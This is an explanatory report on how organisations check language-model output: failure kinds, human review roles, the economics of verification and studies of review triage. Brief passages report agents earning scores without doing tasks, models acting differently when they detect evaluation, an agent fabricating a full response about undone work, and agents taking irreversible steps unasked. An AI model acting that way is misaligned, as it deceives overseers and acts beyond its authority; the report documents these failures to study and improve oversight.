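# Human checking of language models at work: who evaluates failures, and how

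## What counts as a failure and what kinds of checking exist

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of text plausibly. Organisations use such models to answer customers, summarise documents, draft letters and write software. A deployment is a language model used in an organisation's work, together with its prompts (the instructions the model receives), data, tools and interface. The provider supplies the AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. When a hospital buys a note-taking system, the hospital is the deployer and the company that sold it is the provider. An AI laboratory whose staff use its own model is both.

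Language models make errors that someone has to find, judge and correct. This is harder than finding faults in ordinary software because of how the models work.

### How a language model differs from ordinary software

Language models lack most of the properties that make a payroll program easy to test. A payroll program accepts a fixed set of fields, its programmers can write down the correct output for any entry, and a test that passes once will pass again unless somebody changes the code or the data. Users of a language model can type anything and attach any document, so nobody can list the inputs beforehand and try them all.

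The same input can also give different outputs. At each step of a reply, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A different pick early in a reply can change the rest of it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that the differences can be subtle or vast.

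An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on another. Agents are models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser to carry out a task, and the nonprofit evaluator METR gives each agent it tests six independent attempts at every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes results for an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. On the rest it had both successes and failures, so a tester who saw one successful attempt could not have known whether the next would succeed.

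Many of the jobs people give to models have no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same meeting may have almost no sentences in common. METR built its main test suite from tasks that software can score, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it cautions that these are much cleaner than most paid work. Agents perform substantially worse when METR scores their work holistically instead. In November 2026 it added tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. People who knew what a useful evaluation looks like had to read the designs, because no answer key could have settled whether they were useful.

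### Four kinds of failure

A failure is an output or action that does not meet the standard the deployer needs, whether or not anyone notices. The same text can therefore be a failure in one office and acceptable in another. A failure mode is a named, recurring kind of failure, such as citing a document that does not exist. Researchers have listed many failure modes, but four broad kinds are enough to begin with. Suppose a company uses a model to help manage its supplier contracts.

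The simplest failure is a false statement. For example, the model writes that a contract's notice period is sixty days when it is thirty. Anyone who opens the contract can catch this, but it becomes harder when the model also invents supporting evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures from experiments in which several large language models (LLMs) work on a problem together. It uses traces, each of which is the full record of one run: the input, any retrieved material, the tool calls, the intermediate steps and the output. In 567 traces, the answer relied on weak, fabricated or otherwise unsupported evidence.

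An omission leaves out something the reader needed. For example, a model's summary of a contract might give the price, term and notice period correctly but leave out the clause that renews the contract automatically. Someone who checks the summary sentence by sentence will pass it, because each sentence is correct. They would have to read the contract to find the omission. Models also omit information when they work with each other. In 300 traces from the same experiments, a relevant result was available, but the models ignored it, left it out of their debate or did not share it. A model had the material and misread it in only 14 traces. These counts come from research set-ups and don't show how often either problem occurs in an office.

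A model can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. For example, a manager asks what it would cost to leave a contract this year, and the model correctly calculates the cost of leaving at the end of the term. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, includes a checklist that investigators use to compare the user's goal with the one the agent pursued. The checklist distinguishes misunderstanding the request from lacking the information to carry it out. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, lists a related failure mode in which the agent redefines the goal at the outset and does not recognize the change as a deviation. Someone who sees the answer but not the request has almost no chance of catching this kind of error.

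Agents can also take wrong actions. For example, the manager asks for a draft of a cancellation letter, and the agent sends the letter to the supplier. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, distinguishes such errors from false statements. The action has a plausible form but the wrong content, as when an agent issues a valid command with an incorrect value. A wrong action can take effect immediately, while a false statement usually does no damage until somebody relies on it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, describes 25 cases in detail. In three of them, an agent took irreversible steps without asking for confirmation. The paper also describes an agent that held back when it should have gone ahead.

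Real cases mix these kinds of failure. In one *AgentAbstain* case, the agent called no tools and made up its entire response, which would leave a user with undone work and a false account of it. The kind of failure also doesn't reveal its cause. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the same visible symptom may come from an agent choosing the wrong action, an outside tool breaking, or the two interacting.

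### Where a person can step in

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) places human involvement at three stages: during design, at run time, and afterwards, when people inspect errors. For a language model at work, it helps to split run-time oversight into two jobs. If the model writes letters, one job is to stop a bad letter before it goes out, and the other is to notice when this week's letters are worse than last week's.

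Before launch, the deployer can validate a system, which means testing whether it meets a stated standard. It should do so again after any change to the model, the prompts or the data. People are involved even when software does the scoring. METR's staff, for example, use keyword searches, language models and their own reading to flag runs in which an agent may have earned its score without properly doing the task. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs. However, Rao and colleagues note that tests before launch mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently elsewhere.

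Once the system is live, people can review its outputs before anyone uses them. A reviewer examines a particular output and can change or reject it. Some organisations also require sign-off, which means nobody may use the output until a named person has recorded their approval. A lawyer who corrects a model's draft and signs a record approving it has done both. An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches a customer, a court, a patient or a live system. Errors escape partly because people tend to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs, which is called automation bias.

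Monitoring means measuring how a system behaves once it is in use. Rao and colleagues define it broadly as any tracking, evaluation or data collection after a system is at least partly in operation. They divide it into six categories, ranging from whether the system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people. Monitoring doesn't correct failures by itself, so someone must also be able to act on the results. Ditz and colleagues describe people taking manual control, overwriting an inadequate output, or stopping the system and calling in others, such as its developers. The person who intervenes doesn't have to be the user. In their example, a patient talks to a mental-health chatbot while oversight staff follow the exchange and look for signs of danger.

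After an error has done harm, people can still limit the damage, correct the record and find out what happened. Finding out what happened requires traces of the model's steps, because an organisation that kept only the final output often cannot tell whether its model never found a document or found it and ignored it. People can correct errors quickly after release when the work is open to inspection. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others.

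These jobs call for different people. Ditz and colleagues distinguish domain experts, such as doctors or judges, who can assess a particular output, from staff trained to spot malfunctions, who need not be experts in the task. In a hospital, one person might monitor the system's technical functions overall while clinicians evaluate individual outputs. They also adopt four requirements from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need enough knowledge of the system and of what their interventions will do, the power to change the outcome, control over their own actions (which fatigue or threats can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. A reviewer who recognises an error but cannot stop the output does not meet the second requirement.

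### In the loop and on the loop

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how closely a person supervises. A person in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. A person on the loop supervises many outputs or agents and can step in, but an output goes through if they do nothing.

Both kinds of supervision occur at AI laboratories. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which the company's model, Claude, diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer was in the loop for the deployment, though apparently not for the earlier steps. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI researchers increasingly run several agents in parallel, evaluate the results and intervene when a task goes off track, which is supervision on the loop.

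The more work people hand over to AI, the more there is to check. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used some kind of AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 45% of US workers use AI for work at least monthly. Agents also now finish some long tasks on their own. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 35% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

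OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a shift from short, self-contained exchanges to delegated tasks on which an agent runs alone for minutes or hours. One review may therefore cover a day's work. A chatbot's reply is only a few paragraphs long, but the reviewer of an eight-hour task has to choose between checking only the result and reading through a long trace, in which any step may contain an omission or a wrong action. If agents complete about a third of such tasks unaided, someone still has to identify the two thirds that they don't.

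According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still judge which results to pursue in the company's research and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But "people" could mean the user who asked for the work, an expert in its subject, a manager or an outside evaluator, and any of them might read every output, a sample of them or only the ones that draw complaints. Each deployer has to settle who decides that an output is a failure, and how.

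## Why people are said to be needed to judge the output

The usual argument is that a person must assess whether a model's output is good enough. Cappelli, Tambe and Yakubovich made this argument to managers in *Will Large Language Models Really Change How Work Is Done?*, a 2024 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, and concluded that organisations would therefore still need people who understand the work.

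### Output that nobody can test in advance

Cappelli and colleagues argue that somebody has to judge the model output a company can't test, and they call this the output verification problem. A company can run a program that a model has written to see whether it works before anyone depends on it, but it has no such test for a marketing idea or a strategic recommendation. These only have to be good enough, and somebody has to decide whether they are. When the task is simple, an employee who knows the subject can tell by reading the answer. With a harder question, the people asking may not know what a good answer would look like, which is often why they asked. Judging the output then takes knowledge of the field, so a firm that gives its market analysis to a model still needs somebody who understands the market.

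A qualified judge also has to check the output. The article cites an experiment in which white-collar workers could use a language model for a writing task. Most handed in the model's text unedited, though they could have edited it.

The output adjudication problem arises when outputs conflict. Suppose the sales department asks a model whether to open an office in Spain and gets a report in favour, while the finance department words the request differently and gets a report against. Both reports may draw on the same data. Managers settled such disputes long before language models existed, but each side needed days to write its report. Now writing a report takes very little work, while settling the dispute takes as much as it ever did. Cappelli and colleagues doubt that junior employees could settle these disputes with a model's help, because that too requires expertise. They suggest that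 a central office produce the important reports, so that fewer conflicts arise.

Cappelli and colleagues also contrasted language models with employees, who are accountable for their work and can explain how they reached a conclusion. Employees build up a track record, from which an employer can judge how far to trust their next piece of work. The researchers thought language models offered none of this. They described the models' responses as unexplainable and noted that a model can lose the ability to do tasks it used to do well.

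Some of the article describes the models of 2024. It reports that code-generation tools had not raised the success rate of programming tasks. It relies on an experiment with 758 consultants, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 greatly raised productivity on some tasks and significantly lowered it on others. Neither finding is a good guide to current models. But the premise that most work has no test prepared in advance is about the work itself, so a better model does not refute it.

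### Specifying and controlling as work

In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that a growing share of human jobs would consist of controlling AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity, whose economic effects take decades to arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect cognitive work to change the way factory work did. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs were manual. As machines took over that work, people in factories moved to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, managing quality checks and dealing with breakdowns. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying tasks, because saying exactly what one wants is a surprisingly large part of the effort, as people find when they outsource product development.

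Control, in their sense, rarely means reading every output. They argue that if a person has to approve each decision, the organisation loses most of the benefit of automation, and either the approver starts approving decisions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and designs that let people reverse its actions.

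Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example covers only a handful of companies, and a car crash is much easier to notice than a weak market analysis.

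Software engineering provides newer evidence. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, a 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, divides the work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it. Agents have shortened the execution, but people still have to work out what users need and understand a system well enough to answer for it when they release it. The essay cites research on 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, which found that agents multiplied the lines of code written by eight but raised the number of releases by only 30%. That gap would be consistent with human decisions and checks being the bottleneck, but lines of code are a poor measure of work, and agents may simply write longer programs.

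### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, gave the argument a mathematical form. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) For every task they compare the cost of having an agent do it with the cost of having a person check the result. The cost to automate is

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

H stands for the task's complexity, or roughly how many subtle things one would have to measure to tell success from failure. It is high for business strategy and low for routine data entry. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge, and K_IP is proprietary knowledge such as a company's own records. The cost falls as any of these grows. The cost to verify is

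c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm

Here t_fb is the feedback latency, the time it takes to learn the true outcome. Faulty code can produce an error message within milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. S_nm is the checker's accumulated experience, which lets them foresee an outcome without waiting for it, and w is the price of their time. That price covers risk as well as reading time, since whoever approves an investment carries the risk until it succeeds or fails.

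A firm gains by automating a task when c_A is lower than the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to check the result when c_H is lower than its verification budget, B, which is the most it will pay for safety on that task. Together, these two conditions divide all work into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
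| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Finding the notice period in a supplier's contract would fall in the safe industrial zone. Advice on which supplier to depend on for the next ten years could easily fall in the runaway risk zone, because a model can write it in a minute and nobody will know for years whether it was good.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. A firm can be at risk even when the gap is zero. Suppose agents can cheaply do six of a firm's ten tasks and people can afford to check six, but only four tasks are on both lists. The firm could then automate two tasks that it can't afford to check. Such tasks are the source of risk in the framework, and the gap roughly measures how many there are.

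They expect the gap to widen because companies can keep adding computing power, while people gain experience slowly. Automation may even reduce how much experience people gain. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so when agents take over those parts, fewer people become good judges unless firms pay for practice instead. Companies can also train models on the remaining experts' corrections and review notes to automate more of the job.

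A firm in this position has a reason to deploy unchecked output, because it saves the checkers' wages at once, while the errors may surface late and harm somebody else. The firm spends more on verification and hires experts when failure is expensive for it, as in healthcare or finance, but cuts that spending sharply when the penalty is small.

This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in markets, but they accept that companies have often competed by cutting safety when the harm fell on others, as in the American steamboat and meatpacking industries. Both accounts can be right if what matters most is how quickly and visibly errors appear. If a shop's chatbot misquotes prices, customers complain the same day and the shop has to fix it, but they have no reason yet to complain about plausible advice that will fail in five years.

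The equations are assumptions about how costs behave, and some of the conclusions depend on them. If wages are fixed, more experience makes checking cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues also consider wages that rise faster than experience. If wages rise with experience to the power of 1.5, for example, an expert with twice the experience charges about 2.8 times as much and needs half the time, so each check costs about 40% more. A loss of experience would then make checking cheaper, unless scarcity pushed up wages anyway.

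The framework also rests on a claim about the models themselves. In its simplified version, the waste and risk from agents' work equals

(1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

where L_a is the amount of work agents do, s_v is the share of it that people can reliably verify, and τ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the agents' behaviour matches what people want. If τ were 1, unchecked output would do no harm. Catalini and colleagues assume that τ decays when people stop overseeing agents and the gap is positive. If future models stayed reliable without that oversight, much of the danger would disappear, and only evidence about those models can show whether they will.

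### Whether people judge more accurately

People who argue for human judgment often conflate three claims: that people judge more accurately than machines, that only people can set the standard, and that only people can bear responsibility. Better models weaken the claim about accuracy far more than the other two.

Experts can no longer always check a model's mathematics against answers of their own, because models now work on problems that experts have not solved. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the results OpenAI released in October 2026 filled 722 manuscripts and concerned 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

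Models do less well on consistency. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk, Narayanan describes measurements of agents built on models from three leading companies over about two years. Their accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent that is 70% accurate succeeds every time on 70% of tasks, a firm can leave it alone with those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, someone has to check everything. The measurements also covered calibration, which here means whether an agent can tell from its own record of a task whether it succeeded. A well-calibrated agent could ask for help when it needed it, and people could leave the rest of its work unchecked.

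Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the relevant human judge is one who also uses AI. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes this prediction but grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. If the prediction is wrong, a forecaster who overrules the model will usually make the forecast worse.

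People make mistakes too. Cappelli and colleagues note that lawyers or communications staff often have to vet high-stakes letters, whether a person or a model drafted them. The fair comparison is therefore between an organisation's current process, including its checks and mistakes, and the process it would have with a model. Suppose clerks misstate the notice period in four of every hundred contract summaries and a model does so in two. A manager who wants someone to reread all of the model's summaries, but none of the clerks', needs a reason. It might be that the model's mistakes are more serious, or that the same mistake could recur in every office that uses the model.

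Sometimes the existing process works better. AI as Normal Technology cites SWE-chat, a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. In it, code changes that agents wrote with little supervision introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of changes that people wrote alone. A difference that large is hard to dismiss, even though the developers volunteered their logs and may not be typical.

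### Output that a machine can check

Some output doesn't need a person to judge whether it is correct. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A person or a model writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean, and the software checks that every step follows logically, so a reader who trusts the software doesn't have to follow the proof.

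The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. A proof checker such as Lean catches sign errors that a tired reader may miss.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not whether that statement is the one people wanted to prove. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with code could easily have assumed it did. Someone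 still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which takes expertise but usually much less time than checking a long proof.

This kind of checking is becoming more accessible. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Similar methods work outside mathematics. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) suggests using them to show that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract (an agreement that runs as software) limits someone's liability to a certain amount. It describes such problems as easier than formalising research mathematics.

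Catalini and colleagues allow for this, calling it easy verification and giving mathematical proofs as an example. But they also count any check that becomes measurable, such as a software test, as execution from then on. Human verification is then by definition whatever machines cannot yet check, so advances in machine checking can shrink what is left for people but could never show that people are unnecessary for it. People still do most of the judging of a marketing plan or a meeting summary, because nobody can write down a formal statement of what would make one good.

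### Who sets the standard

The claim that only people can set the standard may mean that only people know what it is. This is becoming less true. A model with access to a firm's past corrections can learn what the firm's editors or lawyers usually object to, without anyone writing the rules down, and can apply that to new drafts.

The claim may instead mean that people have the authority to choose the standard. More capable models don't change this much. In the example of the two reports on opening an office in Spain, a more accurate model might settle what the office would cost and how much it would probably sell. But if the finance team cares most about next year's losses and the sales team about growth over ten years, they will still disagree, and neither has made a mistake. The company could let a model decide, but someone would have to choose to do that and tell it how to weigh losses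 against growth.

Mathematicians face a similar choice. Some enthusiasts want to use AI to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) agrees that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems and supports a large, coordinated effort, but warns that one done badly would probably do lasting damage. Even if a model proved theorems faster, mathematicians would still have to decide what they want from the result. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that OpenAI also drew on outside advice, from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, when it decided how to release the manuscripts.

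People can set a standard without reading every output. A manager can decide once what a late-payment notice must contain, and software can apply the decision to thousands of notices. Someone has to revisit the standard when circumstances change or an unforeseen case comes up. AI as Normal Technology argues that as AI takes over more decisions, those decisions stop giving a company an advantage over its competitors, and people move on to the ones that still do.

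### Who bears responsibility

Cappelli and colleagues grouped accountability with track records and explanations, but better tools and record-keeping can supply much of what is needed for track records and explanations. A deployer can score thousands of a model's outputs in a week, far more than a manager sees from one employee, although the scores are valid only until the model or the prompts change. Traces let people reconstruct what an agent read and did, but they don't fully explain why the agent acted as it did.

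A separate argument for human checking is accountability. Employees have a reason to be careful because their employer can discipline or dismiss them. A language model has no job, savings or professional licence to lose, however capable it becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor treat human accountability as something societies can choose to preserve through norms, law and policy, even if the technical obstacles to automation disappear. In a restatement of their views, AI as Normal Technology argues that many limits on AI systems should lie outside those systems, so that technical improvements cannot remove them. This argument is about how people ought to organise work, and it doesn't show that a person would judge any particular output better.

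A person held responsible for the output may not be a good judge of it. Accountability mainly motivates people, and motivation is only one of the four requirements for overseers that Ditz and colleagues adopt. If a company has an employee sign off on three hundred reports a day in a field they don't know, it can blame that employee for errors, but the reports don't get any better.

The responsible party does not have to read the output either. Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to specialise in bearing the risk of agents' work, much as insurers do. Such a firm could cover a shop's losses from wrong price quotes without looking at each quote. To set its premium, it would need to know how often the quotes are wrong and how much a wrong one costs, and it could estimate both from a sample.

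## Choosing which outputs to check, and what the checking costs

A company whose model writes a thousand contract summaries a month can ask people to read all of them. If it can't afford that, it needs triage, which means choosing which outputs a person will review. It can choose by risk, for example by sending a lawyer the summary of every contract worth more than a million euros and not reviewing the rest. Or it can choose by stated confidence, where the model scores its confidence in each output and people read those with the lowest scores. Either way, the company has to decide how large a risk justifies a reviewer's time.

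### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the expected loss it prevents is larger than its cost. Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, a check catches an error with probability s, and the check costs v. L is the extra cost of an error that escapes, compared with one that the reviewer finds and fixes. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the company pays v and still loses p × (1 − s) × L on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. The check therefore pays when

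p × s × L > v

which is the same as p > v / (s × L).

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a one-page brief with nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Looking up one figure takes 3 minutes, so checking all nine takes 27. A wrong figure that reaches the client wastes 600 minutes. If the check catches every error, it saves time overall when more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain one. If it catches only half, the threshold doubles to 9%. A check that misses more errors is therefore worth making in fewer cases.

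A reviewer can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this by using the probability that a field is still wrong after review. Review pays when the probability that the field is correct is below

1 − (probability of error after review) − v / L

With Lijo's figures and a 2% chance of error after review, reviewers should see every field that is less than 93.5% likely to be correct. If an error wastes only 60 minutes, this threshold falls to 53%. Different fields in a document therefore need different thresholds. The threshold should be higher for an account number than for a middle initial, even if both are equally likely to be wrong, because a wrong account number can send money to a stranger.

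Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewer hours and can't check everything that passes the test. They do best to start with the outputs where an hour of checking prevents the largest loss, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. A ten-year sales forecast, for example, is probably wrong, but a reviewer can do little about it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it evaluates how well a review queue works, and it counts a repair as the result of a review only under rules fixed beforehand.

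### How long to check

Reviewers also decide how long to look. Lijo assumes that the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first few minutes then find the most, and each further minute finds less. The checking time that minimises total cost is

V = κ × ln(p / p₀)

Here p₀ is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, the time lost to an escaped error at 600 minutes and the time to repair one at 10 minutes, which puts p₀ at 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of error then warrants about 12 minutes of checking, and one with a 1% chance less than a minute.

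In both cases 0.85% of the finished drafts contain an error. As the model improves, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking, so the work gets faster but no more accurate. Accuracy improves only once the model's error rate falls below 0.85% and the reviewer stops checking. Before then, a company can reduce escaped errors by making the output easier to check, for instance by linking each figure to the line it came from. Lijo found that the rate of escaped errors stays constant only under the assumed curve and drifts under others.

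The reviewer also has to know the model's error rate. In this example, a reviewer who thinks the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the escaped errors are counted. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times its true value loses only about 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, a reviewer therefore loses less time by overestimating it than by underestimating it.

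### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of this theory on AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs drafted by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some drafts and left the others correct. The reviewer's instructions included the costs above and the share of drafts with an error.

In 120 reviews where the stated error rate was accurate, the reviewer looked up either all nine figures or none 96% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer looked up nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, where a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an expected 30 minutes, the reviewer looked up every figure in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above, in all of them.

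This is close to what the rule recommends for someone who must choose between a full check and none. But the reviewer could also have looked up just one figure, which in a separate test caught about a third of the planted errors. A single lookup takes 3 minutes and is worthwhile when the error rate exceeds about 1.6%. The reviewer lost little by skipping it, because at an error rate of 2% the net saving over no lookups was less than a minute per draft.

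Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true share was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was given the true rate, none did. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes in losses from missed errors. Skipping the check would have been correct at a true rate of 3%, so the reviewer reasoned soundly from false information. Warning it that the drafter's record was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews it called the figure unverified but still checked nothing.

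The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. By a standard statistical rule, this puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is under the 4.5% threshold, so people could have stopped checking this kind of brief. The number of error-free drafts a company must check before it can stop is about 3 divided by the threshold, or 67 for a threshold of 4.5% and 352 for one of 0.85%.

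The experiment tested one reviewer model, whose instructions stated the costs. The errors were planted, which may have made them easier to find than natural ones. The results are not direct evidence about people, who rarely know the error rate or the cost of an error.

### Whether stated confidence helps

Using a model's confidence scores to choose which outputs to check works only if wrong outputs get lower scores than correct ones. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated on average, but a reviewer can't use its scores to decide which answers to read. For this reason, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) warns that better average calibration is not enough. Changing the score threshold for review doesn't help if the scores don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

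In practice, uncertainty scores help somewhat in choosing which answers to check. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents a method for estimating a model's uncertainty, includes a modelled example from finance in which confident answers skip review, uncertain ones go to a junior analyst and the least confident go to a senior analyst. Of 1,930 answers, 571 skipped review, and 27 of those were wrong. Routing reduced the modelled cost from $96,500 to $60,244. If the analysts would have caught all 27 errors, the saving is about $1,340 per missed error, so routing saves money overall only if a wrong answer costs less than that on average. In a separate comparison of three models, reviewers still had to read 78% or 79% of the answers to reach 95% accuracy.

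Some models give wrong answers in a confident tone. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, compares asking a model how likely its answer is to be true with using a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is wrong. When reviewers could read 20% of the answers, the probe's ranking caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors made by Qwen3-8B and 12 points more of those made by Gemma-2-9B, both small open models. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose visible outputs already indicated its uncertainty, the probe did no better than the best combination of output signals. A deployer that rents a model from a provider usually can't see the model's internal activity, so it may have to rely on the weaker output signals.

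### From a demonstration to daily use

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much reading stated confidence saves in the document work of a financial firm. The study covered six workflows:

- extracting fixed fields from fund documents
- screening names against a reference list
- checking whether an account statement reconciles with its transactions
- classifying clients under financial regulations
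- summarising a long filing with citations
- comparing fees and terms across several filings

Ahuja ran each workflow on four models in three configurations, for a total of 72 setups, and repeated each setup three times. In the plain configuration, the model only did the task. In the citing configuration, it also had to quote a source passage for each element, state its confidence, and decline to answer where the document gave no support. In the self-checking configuration, it did all this, then reread its output against the source and corrected it.

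Each setup was tested against two standards. To pass the demonstration standard, it had to get everything right on one case in one run, which is roughly what a management committee sees. The production standard required 99% accuracy across all cases and repeats, and identical answers to identical inputs. At least 95% of citations had to appear in the source. Stated confidence also had to separate correct elements from wrong ones, with a score of at least 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

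Of the 72 setups, 57 passed the demonstration standard and 32 passed the production standard. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration standard, 22 fell short on accuracy, but only two of those failed on accuracy alone. The other three failed only because their answers changed between runs. One open model got 32% of the reconciliation elements right. It was about as accurate as guessing when judging whether a statement reconciled, and it gave the correct discrepancy far less often. A demonstration limited to the yes-or-no question could easily have made it look competent.

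To work out how much people would have to read, Ahuja assumed that reviewers start with the elements with the lowest confidence scores and stop at a threshold. Ahuja set the threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of elements.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Share to review | Share to review with hindsight | Setups within the 1% tolerance | Average run time |
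|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 38% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citing | 94.8% | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Requiring citations and confidence halved the reading because reviewers had some basis for skipping elements, but it did not make the models more accurate. With the plain tool, reviewers had to read everything. Three of the citing configuration's 20 setups failed to stay within the 1% limit, so a firm that needs to meet that limit every time could not have relied on the threshold.

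Self-checking looks slightly better because reviewers read only 44%, but in hindsight they needed to read 47%, which helps explain why four setups broke the tolerance. That is just one more setup than with the citing configuration, too small a difference to rank the two, although Ahuja describes self-checking as the only configuration that failed to hold the tolerance. It is clearer that self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain tool, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

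The production standard reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, and a different standard would change the count of 32. Four of the six workflows used synthetic documents, which let Ahuja know the right answers exactly but were cleaner than real ones. In the two workflows that used real filings, none of the setups passed the production standard, and on the summaries the confidence scores were almost useless, at 0.52. The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error they look at. At one stage the answer key contained a mistake, so two models lost marks for correct answers until an implausible result led Ahuja to investigate.

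### Checking only the mismatches

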